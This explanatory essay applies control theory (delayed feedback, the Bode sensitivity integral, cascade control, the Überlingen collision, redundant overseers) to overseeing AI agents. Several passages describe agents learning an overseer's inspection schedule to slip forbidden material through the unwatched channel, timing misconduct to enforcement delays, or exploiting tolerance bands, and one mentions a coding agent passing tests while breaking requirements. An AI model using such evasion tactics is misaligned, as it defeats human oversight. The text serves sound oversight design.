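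Suppose an AI agent makes two kinds of request in equal numbers, and nine in ten of the first kind are harmful but only one in ten of the second. An overseer that blocks the first kind and allows the second is right 90% of the time. If retraining the agent reverses the two proportions, the overseer is right only 10% of the time, worse than a coin toss, even though it still works exactly as before.

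The overseen machine may also learn about the overseer. In the framework of Virgo and colleagues, the observer chooses which machine to treat as the regulator, and the definition of success is otherwise almost symmetric between the two. If an agent reliably avoids being shut down, an observer can attribute beliefs about the overseer to it. Those beliefs might be trivial, as with an agent that never does anything an overseer would punish, or detailed enough to let the agent evade inspection.

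The case for the simplest regulator weakens when an agent can learn the overseer's rule. Suppose an overseer can inspect either email or file transfers each day, but not both. If it always inspects email, an agent that has learned this can send forbidden material by file transfer undetected. Strict alternation is no better once the agent has learned the pattern. If the overseer tosses a coin each day, it catches half of the attempts on average, whichever channel the agent uses. In Conant and Ashby's theorem, the frequency of each state does not depend on the regulator's rule, so they could dismiss random choice as needless complexity. Here the agent chooses its channel in response to the rule, and tossing a coin is the best the overseer can do. The overseer also doesn't have to model the agent's model of the overseer, and so on without end.

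An accurate model of the overseer can also make an agent behave better. Suppose the agent gains one point when a breach goes unnoticed and loses three when the overseer catches it. If the overseer tosses a coin each day to decide whether to inspect, the agent loses one point per breach on average, so an agent that estimates the odds correctly and cares only about points will not attempt one. An agent that does not know about the inspections may still attempt a breach.

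The problem is worse when both machines keep learning from recent experience. Suppose the overseer finds that last week's breaches went through file transfers and moves its inspections there. The agent detects the change and returns to email. A week later the overseer moves its inspections to email, relying on data about how the agent avoided the previous inspection rule.

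## When does correction make a system less stable?

Out-of-date information can cause problems even when nothing in the system learns or tries to evade inspection. The thermostat's radiators, for example, stayed hot too long and heated the room past its set point. The gain and the delay together determine whether such an overshoot shrinks or grows.

### How a late correction overshoots

Suppose a dam keeper wants to hold a reservoir at a target level, but readings arrive a day late. For every centimetre the reading is above the target, the keeper releases enough extra water to lower the level by one centimetre a day, and for every centimetre below, holds back the same amount. When the keeper starts work, the reservoir has been 10 cm too high for some time.

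Every reading that arrives on the first day shows the reservoir 10 cm above its target, so the level falls by 10 cm and reaches the target exactly. But the latest reading is then a day old and still shows the 10 cm excess. The keeper keeps releasing water, more slowly as the readings fall, and by the end of the second day the reservoir is 5 cm too low. The keeper then corrects in the opposite direction, which leaves the level about 2.4 cm too high, and the swings gradually die away.

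A stricter keeper lowers the level by two centimetres a day for every centimetre of excess. The reservoir reaches the target after half a day and keeps falling until it is 15 cm too low. It then rises to nearly 21 cm too high, and each later swing is larger than the one before. Only the gain has changed; the readings are as accurate and arrive as quickly as before.

Both keepers follow the simplest equation for a delayed loop:

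dx/dt = −b × x(t − τ)

Here x is the deviation from the target, b is the gain and τ is the delay. The deviation changes at a rate of −b times its value one delay earlier. Its behavior depends only on the product of b and τ. *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (2020) gives the limits for a gain of 1, and changing the unit of time extends them to any gain.

| Gain × delay | What happens to a deviation |
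|---|---|
| Up to 1/e (about 0.37) | It shrinks without overshooting |
| Between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57) | It overshoots, by less each time |
| Exactly π/2 | It can swing for ever at the same size |
| Above π/2 | It swings more and more widely |

A mathematical appendix to *Delayed control driven oscillations in plant roots* (2026) derives the upper limit and shows that a full swing at that limit lasts four times the delay. Each reading is therefore a quarter of a swing old. As the reservoir falls past its target, the keeper receives the reading taken when the water was highest, so he releases water fastest just when he should stop.

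A stricter regulator must act with less delay to keep the loop stable. With a gain of 0.5 a day, the loop stays stable with a delay of up to about 3.1 days. With a gain of 2 a day, the limit is only about 0.8 of a day, or 19 hours. To avoid overshooting altogether, the delay must be no more than about 18 hours at the lower gain and four and a half hours at the higher.

Real delays vary from case to case, which helps keep a loop stable. In *Optimal linear stability condition for scalar differential equations with distributed delay*, Bernard and Crauste (2014) proved that a loop that is stable with a fixed delay is also stable with varying delays that have the same average. An engineer who knows only the average delay can therefore make the conservative assumption that every delay is that long.

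### An institution that punishes late

The same limit appears in a model of an institution that punishes misconduct after a lag. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, a preprint by an independent researcher, considers a population in which a fraction x of the agents behave "radically", meaning that they pursue their own advantage at the risk of punishment. The fraction changes as follows:

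dx/dt = x(1 − x) × [a − C × p(x(t − Δ))]

Here a is the advantage of radical behaviour, C is the loss from being punished, and Δ is the institution's delay. The probability of punishment, p, rises from low to high as the fraction of radical agents that the institution observed a time Δ earlier passes a threshold. When the bracket is positive, radical behaviour is advantageous on balance and spreads. The factor x(1 − x) slows the change when nearly all agents behave alike.

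The population is in balance when the expected punishment cancels the advantage. In one of Itkin's examples, the advantage a is 2 and the punishment C is 7, so the balance is where the probability of punishment is 2/7, with about 63% of the agents behaving radically. If the institution reacts at once, the population returns to this balance after any small disturbance. If it reacts late, small deviations follow the reservoir equation, with b equal to C × x(1 − x) × the slope of p at the balance point. In the example b is about 3.3, so the balance becomes unstable once the delay exceeds about 0.47 time units. If the institution switches from tolerance to punishment twice as sharply, the limit falls to about 0.25.

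Itkin also proved that just beyond the limit the swings settle at a fixed size instead of growing for ever. In the reservoir equation they do grow for ever, because the equation leaves out everything that would restrain a large swing.

To test whether the effect holds in a messier model, Itkin simulated 240 agents in six communities, with 50 runs of 500 steps for each combination of settings. At every step each agent chose to be loyal, moderate or radical. Fixed-policy agents chose at random with unchanging probabilities. Reactive agents had no memory and followed a threshold rule, becoming more radical whenever the institution's alarm was low. Learning agents kept a table of how well each action had worked in each situation. The figures show how many runs ended in what Itkin calls "runaway".

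| Delay (steps) | Fixed-policy agents | Learning agents | Reactive agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 18% | 80% |
| 8 | 0% | 32% | 96% |
| 14 | 0% | 50% | 96% |
| 20 | 0% | 66% | 96% |

Itkin called a run "runaway" if radical agents exceeded 40% of the population at any point in the second half. Their average share over that half never exceeded 30% in those runs, so "runaway" is a strong word for what were large but bounded swings. Raising the cut-off to 50% lowers the runaway rate for reactive agents at a delay of 20 from 96% to 64%, although the ranking of the three types stays the same.

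Reactive agents do badly because they all move together. When the alarm is low, they all become more radical, and the institution does not react until several steps later. Its punishment then drives them all back, the alarm falls, and the cycle starts again. Stability fell abruptly as the delay grew, with 90% of runs stable at a delay of two steps and 62% running away at a delay of three.

The fixed-policy agents are immune only because they ignore punishment, so their steadiness doesn't help an institution that wants to deter them. The learning agents respond to punishment but also remember it, and Itkin argues that this memory stops them from exploiting every lull in punishment. Even without any delay, however, only about 42% of their runs were stable.

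Itkin concludes that institutions should shorten their delays before they try to restrict how agents adapt. The evidence on delay is stronger than the evidence on learning, because the simulated learners distinguish only 36 situations and cannot communicate or plan. An AI agent that worked out the length of the delay could time its misconduct accordingly, but the simulation does not test this.

The simulation supports the warning about strict regulators. With learning agents and a delay of 15 steps, the share of runs with runaway rose from 16% to 64% as Itkin made the institution's response sharper. But Itkin also cites 2012 work by Iijima on a class of models in which the balance stays stable however long the delay is. Whether these results apply to a real institution therefore depends on how the people or machines it regulates respond to it.

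### What feedback cannot remove

Even a stable feedback loop makes some disturbances worse. Engineers measure this with the sensitivity, S. For a disturbance that repeats at a given frequency, S is the size of the error with feedback divided by its size without feedback. An S of 0.1 means feedback removes 90% of the error, and an S of 2 means feedback doubles it.

The milder dam keeper, with a gain of 1 a day and a delay of one day, handles slow changes well. If wet and dry weather alternate over a two-month cycle, the keeper reduces the swings in the water level to about a tenth of their uncorrected size. If the weather alternates over about five days, the keeper's corrections are so far out of step that they triple the swings.

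The engineer Hendrik Bode found an exact rule for this trade-off:

∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0, taken over all frequencies ω from zero to infinity

Feedback multiplies the disturbance at each frequency by some factor. The logarithm of that factor is negative where feedback reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, and when it is plotted against frequency, the negative and positive areas cancel. Suppose a controller halves all disturbances within a band of frequencies one unit wide. It must then double them across another band one unit wide, or amplify them by about 19% across a band four units wide. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down on one part of a waterbed raises another.

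The trade-off is worse for a system that is unstable without its controller. If its deviations would grow without control in proportion to e^(pt), where t is time, the integral equals π × p instead of zero, so the amplification must exceed the reduction.

In his 1989 lecture *Respect the Unstable*, Stein (2003) compared a control designer to a ditch digger who can move dirt but never get rid of it. The dirt is the quantity in Bode's integral. Some theorists argued that the designer could spread it so thinly over the infinite range of high frequencies that nobody would notice. Stein replied that no physical equipment behaves predictably above a certain frequency, which he called the available bandwidth, so all the dirt has to fit below it.

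His main example was the X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings. It was so unstable at some speeds that flying it by hand would have been like balancing a stick one foot long. Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, writes out Stein's estimate of the worst amplification that the designers had to accept, assuming a simplified shape for the sensitivity curve:

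worst amplification = exp[(π × p + Ω₁) / Ωₐ]

All three quantities are in radians per second. The aircraft's rate of divergence, p, was 6. The designers wanted good control up to a frequency Ω₁ of 3, and the available bandwidth Ωₐ was 40. The result is about 1.73, so at some frequencies the controller would make disturbances 73% larger. For a stable aircraft with the same equipment, p is zero and the increase is 8%. With half the available bandwidth, the unstable aircraft's controller would have nearly tripled some disturbances.

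Several teams designing a controller for the X-29 aircraft argued for years about what the others were doing wrong before they accepted that no controller could meet the usual safety margins. The sponsors relaxed the requirement, and the X-29 completed 374 test flights.

Grauer checked the calculation against detailed models of the aircraft. He confirmed that 40 was a reasonable value for the available bandwidth, but found that it depended on the control law as well as the hardware. He judged Stein's method useful for insight but too imprecise for setting design limits.

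In the form given here, Bode's rule applies only to a single loop that is linear, does not change over time and is stable once the controller is switched on. The loop's response must also fall off quickly enough at high frequencies. Chen notes in *principles of feedback design* that this is usual in mechanical systems. In *Bode’s Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019) work through a system whose response falls off more slowly, and there the reduction exceeds the amplification.

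A population of AI agents is nonlinear and changes over time, so nobody can use the formula to calculate how much an overseer will amplify disturbances. The rule is still a good reason to test an overseer against disturbances at many frequencies. A company that tests it only with slow, steady misconduct could miss a frequency at which the overseer makes misconduct worse. Accepting some amplification can still be worthwhile if disturbances are common at the frequencies where the overseer helps and rare at the others.

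### Four remedies and their costs

The obvious remedy for an oscillating loop is to lower the gain. With a gain of 0.3 a day and a delay of one day, the dam keeper never overshoots. But a lower gain leaves a larger lasting error, like the thermostat's when it settled below 20 °C. If a new stream adds 6 cm a day to the reservoir, the level settles 6 cm too high at a gain of 1 and 20 cm too high at a gain of 0.3. An institution that responds gently to misconduct will likewise tolerate more of it.

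Prediction can reduce the effective delay. At the end of the first day, the keeper's latest reading still shows 10 cm too much. If the keeper subtracts the 10 cm released since that reading, the estimated excess is zero, and the keeper can stop the release at the target level. The prediction is only as good as the keeper's knowledge of the reservoir. If rain raised the level by 4 cm during the day, the prediction is wrong by 4 cm until a new reading arrives. An AI agent that has changed its strategy since the last inspection would cause the same kind of error.

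Aircraft designers use a simple form of prediction called lead compensation, which responds to how quickly the error is changing as well as to its size. Grauer found that it widened the X-29's usable bandwidth from about 25 to 40 radians per second. The same solution was not available for the X-59, a quieter supersonic aircraft, because its structure begins to flex at about half the frequency of the X-29's, which leaves only a narrow range of frequencies for the controller to use.

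A rate limit restricts how fast the correction can change. This keeps a controller from overreacting to one bad reading, but a large disturbance can change faster than the correction can. Saab's Gripen fighter crashed on landing in 1989, during one of its first test flights. According to Stein, investigators attributed the accident to unstable oscillations, which arose when the control surfaces could not move as fast as the control law required. Engineers redesigned the control law, but a second aircraft crashed in 1993 for similar reasons. Stein explains that designers can allow for slow control surfaces by assuming a lower bandwidth, but they must then accept poorer performance because of Bode's integral.

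Stein gives the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 as a more serious example, though he warns that his account is much simplified. At low power, more steam in the reactor strengthened the reaction, which produced more steam. When the power began to climb, the automatic controller inserted its control rods at full speed, but by Stein's estimate the power was doubling in less than half a second. The operators had earlier disabled automatic shutdown circuits that would have acted in time. Stein criticises the designers for relying on written rules against running the reactor at low power instead of building equipment to enforce them.

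In both accidents, the limit slowed the correction while the disturbance kept growing. Slowing down the thing being controlled is often safer, and Stein recommends limiting the commands that operators can give to an unstable machine. The equivalent for AI agents is a cap on how many payments or messages each one can send per minute, though this also slows their legitimate work.

The remaining remedy is a band within which the regulator takes no action. If the keeper ignores any deviation of less than 3 cm, waves and small measurement errors no longer cause pointless corrections. But the reservoir can then stay nearly 3 cm off target indefinitely, and an agent that learns where the band ends can misbehave up to that limit. The band also does not fix an excessive gain, so the stricter keeper, starting 10 cm too high, would still overshoot by more than 14 cm.

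### When machines act in seconds and institutions in months

Suppose an institution takes 90 days to detect misconduct by AI agents, decide what to do and enforce the decision. Under the limit for the simple loop, it must correct less than 2% of a deviation per day to avoid causing growing swings. At that rate, it will need months to deal with a problem that a machine may have created in an afternoon.

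Some problems also grow on their own. If harmful activity doubles every hour, a regulator that responds in proportion to an old reading can stabilize it only if the delay is less than about 1.4 hours. With a longer delay, no gain is stable, because a low gain cannot keep up with the growth and a high one causes swings that get larger. An institution that takes 90 days to respond cannot stabilize such a system, but a machine overseer that responds in ten seconds might.

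The benefit depends on keeping the gain low. Suppose the institution used to correct 1% of a deviation per day, making gain times delay 0.9. Its corrections overshot, but the swings died away. A machine overseer with the same gain and a delay of ten seconds would not overshoot, but it would still take more than three months to remove most of a deviation. Its owners would want quicker results. If they raised the gain to 9% per second, gain times delay would be 0.9 again. The overshoot would be as large as before in proportion to the disturbance, but a full swing would take about 50 seconds instead of 15 months, too fast for a person to diagnose the fault and step in.

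The owners could settle for a lower gain. At 1% per second, the overseer would remove nearly two-thirds of a deviation in a minute and a half without overshooting. But they might not stop there, because a higher gain always seems to offer a smaller remaining error. Owners whose overseers face rival machines have a further reason to keep raising it.

Making an overseer smarter does little to make up for its delay. Itkin replaced the institution's fixed policy with a regulator that learned how much force to use but received information just as late. Runaway fell from 32% to 20% of runs, while smaller oscillations rose from 32% to 40%. With only 50 runs for each version, the fall in runaway could be due to chance, and Itkin treats the result as exploratory.

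Installing a fast machine at one stage may not shorten the total delay by much either. *Implementable state feedback for two-gene regulatory networks* (2026) describes two genes that regulate each other, each with its own delay. The delays affect the loop's stability only through their sum. Suppose the institution spends 30 of its 90 days detecting misconduct and 60 approving a penalty. A machine that detects misconduct instantly would still leave a 60-day delay, so the institution could safely raise its gain by only half.

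The institution could avoid this by letting the overseer handle individual cases and deciding only how strongly the overseer may react. Corrections would then no longer have to wait 60 days. But the institution would still be a regulator with its own delay. If it tightened the overseer's settings sharply after every bad quarter and loosened them after every quiet one, it could produce the same swings over years.

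## How are controllers stacked in layers, and when does it work?

An institution stacks one controller on another when it leaves individual cases to a fast overseer and adjusts only the overseer's settings. Engineers call this arrangement cascade control and have long used it in electric motors.

### A loop inside a loop

Suppose a motor has to turn a telescope through 90 degrees and stop on a star. An inner loop controls speed by measuring how fast the telescope is turning, comparing that with a target speed and adjusting the motor's current. An outer loop controls position by measuring the angle still to go and setting the inner loop's target speed, say 2 degrees per second for every remaining degree. The target starts at 180 degrees per second and falls to zero as the telescope reaches the star.

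If a gust of wind slows the telescope, the speed loop corrects the motor before much of a position error builds up. The outer loop doesn't need information about wind, friction or current, because it can treat the motor as a device that turns at whatever speed it is given. An engineer can also easily protect the gears by capping the target speed passed between the loops at 50 degrees per second, whatever the outer loop calculates.

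This works only if the inner loop responds quickly. In the simplest model, the speed v changes as follows:

dv/dt = a × (target speed − v), where target speed = b × remaining angle

Here a is the rate at which the inner loop removes a speed error, and b is the outer loop's gain. The table shows what happens when a changes and b stays at 2 per second.

| Inner rate a (per second) | Ratio a/b | Overshoot past the star |
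|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | None |
| 8 | 4 | None |
| 2 | 1 | About 15 degrees |
| 0.5 | 1/4 | About 40 degrees |

Any ratio below 4 produces some overshoot. The outer loop lowers the target speed as the star approaches, but a slow inner loop is still following earlier, higher targets. Real motors have further lags, so engineers often make the inner loop five to ten times as fast as the outer one.

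Many motor drives have a third loop, inside the speed loop, that controls the current. In a simple model of such a drive, the current and speed loops together are stable at any setting. The position loop would also be stable at any setting if the motor reached each target speed instantly. But all three loops together become unstable if the position loop's rate exceeds the current loop's rate, whatever the speed loop's setting. Maxwell met this difficulty in his compound governor.

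The same mistake is easy to make when people run the outer loop. If an overseer needs a month to get a group of AI agents to meet a new target, managers who revise the target every week are reacting to the effects of targets they have already replaced.

### Changing the settings when a limit is breached

The telescope's outer loop acts all the time. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), a book about how a nervous system could learn to keep an animal alive, Ashby described a second loop that acts only intermittently. An animal survives only if certain quantities, such as body temperature, stay within limits. Ashby called these essential variables. The first loop responds to everyday disturbances, and its settings stay fixed until an essential variable goes outside its limits. The second loop then changes those settings. Ashby called a system with both loops ultrastable.

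Ashby built the homeostat in 1948 from four electrically linked units, each with a magnet that could swing. When a magnet swung too far, a switch in its unit moved to another of 25 settings, whose values Ashby had picked at random. The four switches had 390,625 possible combinations, and they kept moving until the machine reached one at which all four magnets settled. If Ashby reversed a connection, which turned negative feedback into positive, the machine searched again until it found settings that suited the new wiring. A thermostat with a second loop of this kind could recover if an electrician crossed its wires.

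The second loop must be slow enough for each setting to take full effect before it checks the result. If a room's temperature takes ten minutes to settle and the second loop checks it after two, the loop will discard settings that would have worked.

A random search also becomes impractically slow as the number of parts grows. Suppose twenty units each have an even chance of finding a good setting on each trial. If all twenty must be right at once, the search takes about a million trials on average. If each unit can keep a good setting once it finds one, searching one unit at a time takes about forty. Ashby concluded that a large system can adapt reasonably quickly only if its parts are largely independent of one another much of the time.

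### The two watchmakers

The economist Herbert Simon reached a similar conclusion in his 1962 essay *The Architecture of Complexity*. He imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers keep phoning, and whenever a watchmaker answers, the assembly he is working on falls apart. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger group, and joins ten larger groups into a watch, for 111 small assemblies in all.

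Suppose the chance of a call is 1 in 100 each time a watchmaker adds a part. On each attempt, Hora finishes an assembly of ten with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about nine times in ten. Tempus finishes a watch with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 43 times in a million. Including lost work, Hora adds about 1,170 parts for each finished watch and Tempus about 2.3 million. At a minute per part, Hora needs about 20 hours and Tempus more than four years of continuous work. Tempus therefore takes about 2,000 times as long as Hora, though Simon's rougher calculation put the ratio at about 4,000 to 1.

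The story explains why complex things that survive interruptions tend to have stable parts. It does not show that one part should control another, since none of Hora's small assemblies controls the others. Simon's idea of near-decomposability is more relevant to control. A system is nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than the interactions between them. Each part behaves almost independently over short periods, though over longer ones the parts affect one another through their overall condition alone.

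Simon's example was a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions within them. Suppose temperature differences within a room halve every hour, while differences between rooms halve every 50 hours. After six hours, an 8 °C difference within a room has shrunk to about 0.1 °C, but an 8 °C difference between two rooms is still more than 7 °C. A controller for the whole building therefore needs only one temperature per room, as long as it does not try to act within the hour.

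This gives a physical reason for running the loops at different speeds, and a test for whether layering suits a group of AI agents. If the agents in one team exchange thousands of messages an hour but contact other teams once a day, a supervisor can work from a daily summary of each team. Such a summary is unsafe when any agent can message any other, because a detail it omits may matter to another team within minutes.

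### How much the upper layers should do

Stafford Beer set out his viable system model in *Brain of the Firm* (1972) and later books, arguing that any organisation able to survive on its own needs five functions. A delivery company might divide them as follows.

| Function | Task | In a delivery company |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operations | Do the organisation's work | Depots that deliver parcels |
| 2. Coordination | Stop the units from disrupting one another | A timetable for a shared loading bay |
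| 3. Control | Allocate resources, set common rules and audit the units | An office that assigns vans and makes spot checks |
| 4. Intelligence | Study the outside world and plan for change | Planners who follow fuel prices and competitors |
| 5. Policy | Set the purpose and balance present needs against future ones | The board |

Coordination is easy to overlook. Without the timetable, two depots might both send their vans early to avoid a queue, meet at the bay, and both send them late the next day. The timetable prevents this without daily orders to either depot. Control and intelligence tend to conflict, since the control office wants to run the present fleet efficiently and the planners may want to replace it, so the board has to settle the matter.

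The scheme is recursive: each operating unit contains the same five functions. A depot has its own drivers, rota, manager, someone watching for local roadworks, and a sense of its purpose. The company may itself be an operating unit of a larger group. Each unit therefore handles most of the variety that arises within it. If 40 depots each make 50 decisions a day and pass up only the 1% they cannot settle, head office receives 20 cases instead of 2,000. Beer also included an alarm that could bypass the normal layers when a unit failed to fix a serious problem in time.

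His rule was that upper levels should restrict a unit's freedom only as far as the cohesion of the whole requires. Head office may fix the hours at the shared bay, because one depot's late vans block another's, but it has no such reason to choose a driver's route through a town.

Beer's rule gives managers a direction but no way to measure how much power cohesion requires, so those who want more can always claim that cohesion requires it. Simon's criterion helps because someone can at least try to measure how strongly one unit's decisions affect the others. Organisations are also harder to test than motors. Beer's largest attempt, Project Cybersyn in Chile, ended when the government that had commissioned it fell.

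### Simple fast layers and flexible slow ones

Engineers divide the work in the same way in robots and aircraft. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (Matni, Ames and Doyle, 2024) describes a common three-layer pattern. The top layer makes complicated decisions slowly, such as which places a robot should visit. The middle layer plans a path. The bottom layer keeps the robot on the path, and because it must react very quickly, it can use only simple rules. The Apollo spacecraft had a similar division between guidance, which planned a route, and control, which fired the engines to follow it.

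In one example, a small wheeled robot has to visit the centre of a floor and then a corner. The top layer divides the floor into a grid of 196 squares and chooses which squares to cross. It plans as if the robot could move sideways, and the lower layers handle the fact that it can't. The top layer sends down only a planned path, and the lower layers send back only the tracking error.

Matni and colleagues derive this structure from one large problem, finding commands that reach the goal safely. They write the planned motion and the actual motion as two variables that should be equal, then allow them to differ and add a penalty for the gap. The planner can then work on one variable and the fast controller on the other, but this leaves an error that neither can remove alone.

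How fast the lower layer must be depends on the safety rule. Take a robot heading for a wall. The planner limits its approach speed to α metres per second for each metre of remaining distance, and the fast layer removes any speed error at a rate λ. Matni and colleagues give a theorem which, in this simple case, guarantees that the robot never hits the wall if λ is greater than α and

starting distance ≥ initial speed error / (λ − α)

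With α equal to 1 per second and λ equal to 5, a robot that starts 2 metres per second off its safe speed needs at least half a metre. If λ is only 1.5, it needs four metres. If λ is below α, the theorem guarantees nothing, though the robot might still stop in time.

When the fast layer follows the planner's commands closely, the planner doesn't need to account for how the machine moves. In one demonstration, engineers used the same rule for safe speeds to steer both a drone and a four-legged robot around obstacles, though the two machines move very differently.

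In another experiment, a four-legged robot walked across stepping stones. With the safety rule in both the planning layer and the fast layer, the robot missed no stones in 140 steps. With the rule only in the fast layer it failed five times, and with the rule only in the planning layer six times. These are small numbers from a single robot, but they fit the theory. The planner can look several steps ahead using a rough model of the body, while the fast layer uses a detailed model but looks only a short way ahead.

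The theory is still young. Matni and colleagues leave model errors and random disturbances out of their basic formulation and call handling them an important open problem. They also attribute the success of existing architectures, from bacteria to the internet, largely to evolution by trial and error. Engineers therefore have many working layered systems to study but much less theory to help them design a new one.

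### Two sets of orders over Lake Constance

Air traffic control is also layered. Controllers on the ground keep aircraft apart by planning minutes ahead. As a last defence, large aircraft carry the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which works independently of the ground. It detects the radio transponders of nearby aircraft and first warns the pilots of traffic. If there is still a risk of collision, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The units on the two aircraft exchange signals so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

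On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were both flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich noticed too late and instructed the Tupolev to descend. TCAS then advised the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew kept following the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

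The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, shows how little time the upper layer had. The Boeing's crew received the TCAS order to descend 36 seconds before the collision. They were busy carrying it out and did not report the descent to Zurich until 23 seconds later, when 13 seconds were left. No automatic link sent TCAS's advice to the controller. He was working alone, and the company's management had tolerated that practice at night for years.

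The two TCAS units coordinated correctly, but the fault lay in how the layers were connected. In the telescope, the position loop can act only through the speed loop, so the motor never receives two contradictory commands. At Überlingen, the air traffic controller and TCAS both instructed the pilots directly, so in the last minute two controllers were commanding one aircraft. The written rules did not settle which had priority, and the BFU found the regulations and manuals incomplete and partly contradictory.

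TCAS could work only if pilots had a clear rule for when it conflicted with a controller. FlightGlobal quotes the investigators' conclusion that the system's design allows pilots only to follow a resolution advisory, even if that means departing from a controller's instructions. Two Japanese airliners had already come within about 135 metres of colliding in 2001 after a similar conflict of orders. Japan published its report on that incident eleven days after the Überlingen collision, and the International Civil Aviation Organization clarified in November 2003 that pilots must follow TCAS. The rule-makers acted as a very slow outer loop that changed the rule only after a limit had been breached twice.

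The rule they chose gives the lower layer priority over the higher one because the lower layer's loop is faster, though this may seem odd in a hierarchy. A controller who needs many seconds to learn what the aircraft are doing should not overrule a machine that updates its information continually. The controller keeps authority over everything that happens earlier.

The problem recurred after the rule was clarified. In June 2011 a Germanwings Airbus and a small business jet nearly collided over Switzerland. The Swiss Accident Investigation Board's *Final Report no. 2165* covers the incident. According to a summary of the Swiss findings that Squawk7777 (2013) reposted on a pilots' forum, the aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally. One crew first followed TCAS, then switched to the controller's instructions.

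Engineers have since changed TCAS as well as the rule. It can now reverse its advice during an encounter if the other aircraft does the opposite of what it should. This makes the lower layer safer than one that depends on everyone following the rule. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, found that a reversal would have prevented the Überlingen collision if the Boeing had climbed while the Tupolev kept descending.

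### Layers inside an AI agent

Wang and colleagues propose a similar two-speed design for AI agents that work on long tasks. They are concerned about goal drift, in which error messages and partial results crowd out the original instructions over hundreds of steps. A coding agent may then make the latest test pass while breaking what the customer asked for.

To keep the goal from drifting, a fast inner loop would show the agent the original specification every 20 to 50 steps, along with lists of what is finished, what remains and what is failing. If the failures did not decrease over several checks in a row, a slow outer loop could restate the goal, break it into smaller ones or ask a person. With checks every 50 steps and a threshold of three in a row without improvement, the agent would work for at least 150 steps before the outer loop intervened.

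Wang and colleagues present this in a position paper, without experiments, and say that the outer loop remains largely unimplemented in current systems. They describe ultrastability as an outer loop that redraws the limits, whereas Ashby's second loop changed the settings and left the essential limits alone. This difference matters for safety because an agent that responds to repeated breaches by widening its limits can satisfy any rule. For research agents, Wang and colleagues do require evidence and explicit confirmation before a revised question replaces the original one, but that protection depends on the judgment of whoever confirms the change.

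A more mathematical proposal comes from Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*. They classify an AI controller by what it may change while it runs. At level 1 it changes nothing. At level 2 it adapts its own parameters, at level 3 it chooses between strategies or tools, at level 4 it rearranges the workflow, and at level 5 it revises its goals. Each additional freedom uses up part of a fixed margin of stability, which they call a budget. For an agent that adapts, switches strategies and acts with some delay, the condition is:

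γ > adaptation cost + delay cost + (ln ν)/τ

Here γ is the rate at which disturbances die away if the agent changes nothing. The agent keeps each strategy for at least τ seconds on average, and each switch can multiply a measure of the system's deviation by up to ν.

The simulation uses two control strategies, both stable on their own, with γ equal to 0.609 and ν equal to 2.2. An agent that does not adapt and has no delay must stay with each strategy for at least about 1.3 seconds on average. In the stable case, adaptation subtracts 0.120 from γ and delay subtracts 0.075, which raises the minimum to about 1.9 seconds. The agent switches every 4 seconds, which subtracts another 0.197 and leaves 0.217, so the system settles. In the other case, the agent adapts much faster, has a longer delay and switches every 0.4 seconds. The total to be subtracted exceeds γ by 4.662, and the system diverges.

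The condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary, so an agent that exceeds the limit may still be stable. The diverging case exceeds the limit nearly ninefold, so it shows little about what happens close to it. The simulated system also has only two physical variables and contains no language model. Still, the result identifies a risk that testing each strategy separately would miss, because an agent can cause instability by switching too often between strategies that are safe on their own.

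Eslami and Yu suggest preventing this with a band around the switching point. Suppose the agent changes strategy only when a score rises above 0.5 or falls below −0.5, and the score can change by at most 0.4 per second. Its switches will then be at least 2.5 seconds apart.

The budget is much harder to enforce when different agents control different parts of it. Suppose one agent adapts the parameters, another chooses strategies and a third calls slow external tools, and each uses 0.25 of the 0.609 available. Each is well under the limit on its own, but together they use 0.75. Eslami and Yu note that no single agent can generally check the condition, so the agents would need either a shared budget or a supervisor. They leave stability with several interacting agents to future work. A supervisor would also need to know how much of the budget each agent's changes use, which they acknowledge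 may be hard to bound for decision processes that involve large language models.

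## Does adding overseers always add safety?

Any supervisor can make mistakes. How much a second supervisor helps depends on how often the two would make the same mistake.

### Three overseers with a shared blind spot

Suppose three overseers independently check every action an AI agent attempts, and each misses 10% of the harmful ones. A harmful action then gets past all three one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). A fourth overseer would reduce that to one in ten thousand.

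Now suppose that a fifth of each overseer's misses have a cause that affects all three, such as a gap in their training data. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a mathematical model of systems made up of several AI agents, represents this as a common shock. With probability ρ, a single outcome applies to all of them, and otherwise each succeeds or fails independently. For N overseers that each miss a fraction ε, this gives:

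chance that all miss = ρ × ε + (1 − ρ) × ε^N

With ρ at 0.2 and ε at 0.1, three overseers together miss about 2% of harmful actions, roughly twenty times as many as three independent ones would. A hundred overseers would still miss 2%, because adding overseers shrinks only the second term. Engineers call it common-cause failure when several safeguards fail at once for the same reason.

Adding overseers also adds false alarms. If any of the three can halt the agent, and each raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless actions, together they halt about 3% of them. Suppose the agent attempts 10,000 actions a day and ten of them are harmful. One overseer stops nine of the ten and wrongly halts about 100 harmless actions. Three overseers with the shared blind spot stop 9.8 on average and wrongly halt about 297. The two extra overseers therefore stop less than one more harmful action a day and wrongly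 halt nearly 200 more harmless ones.

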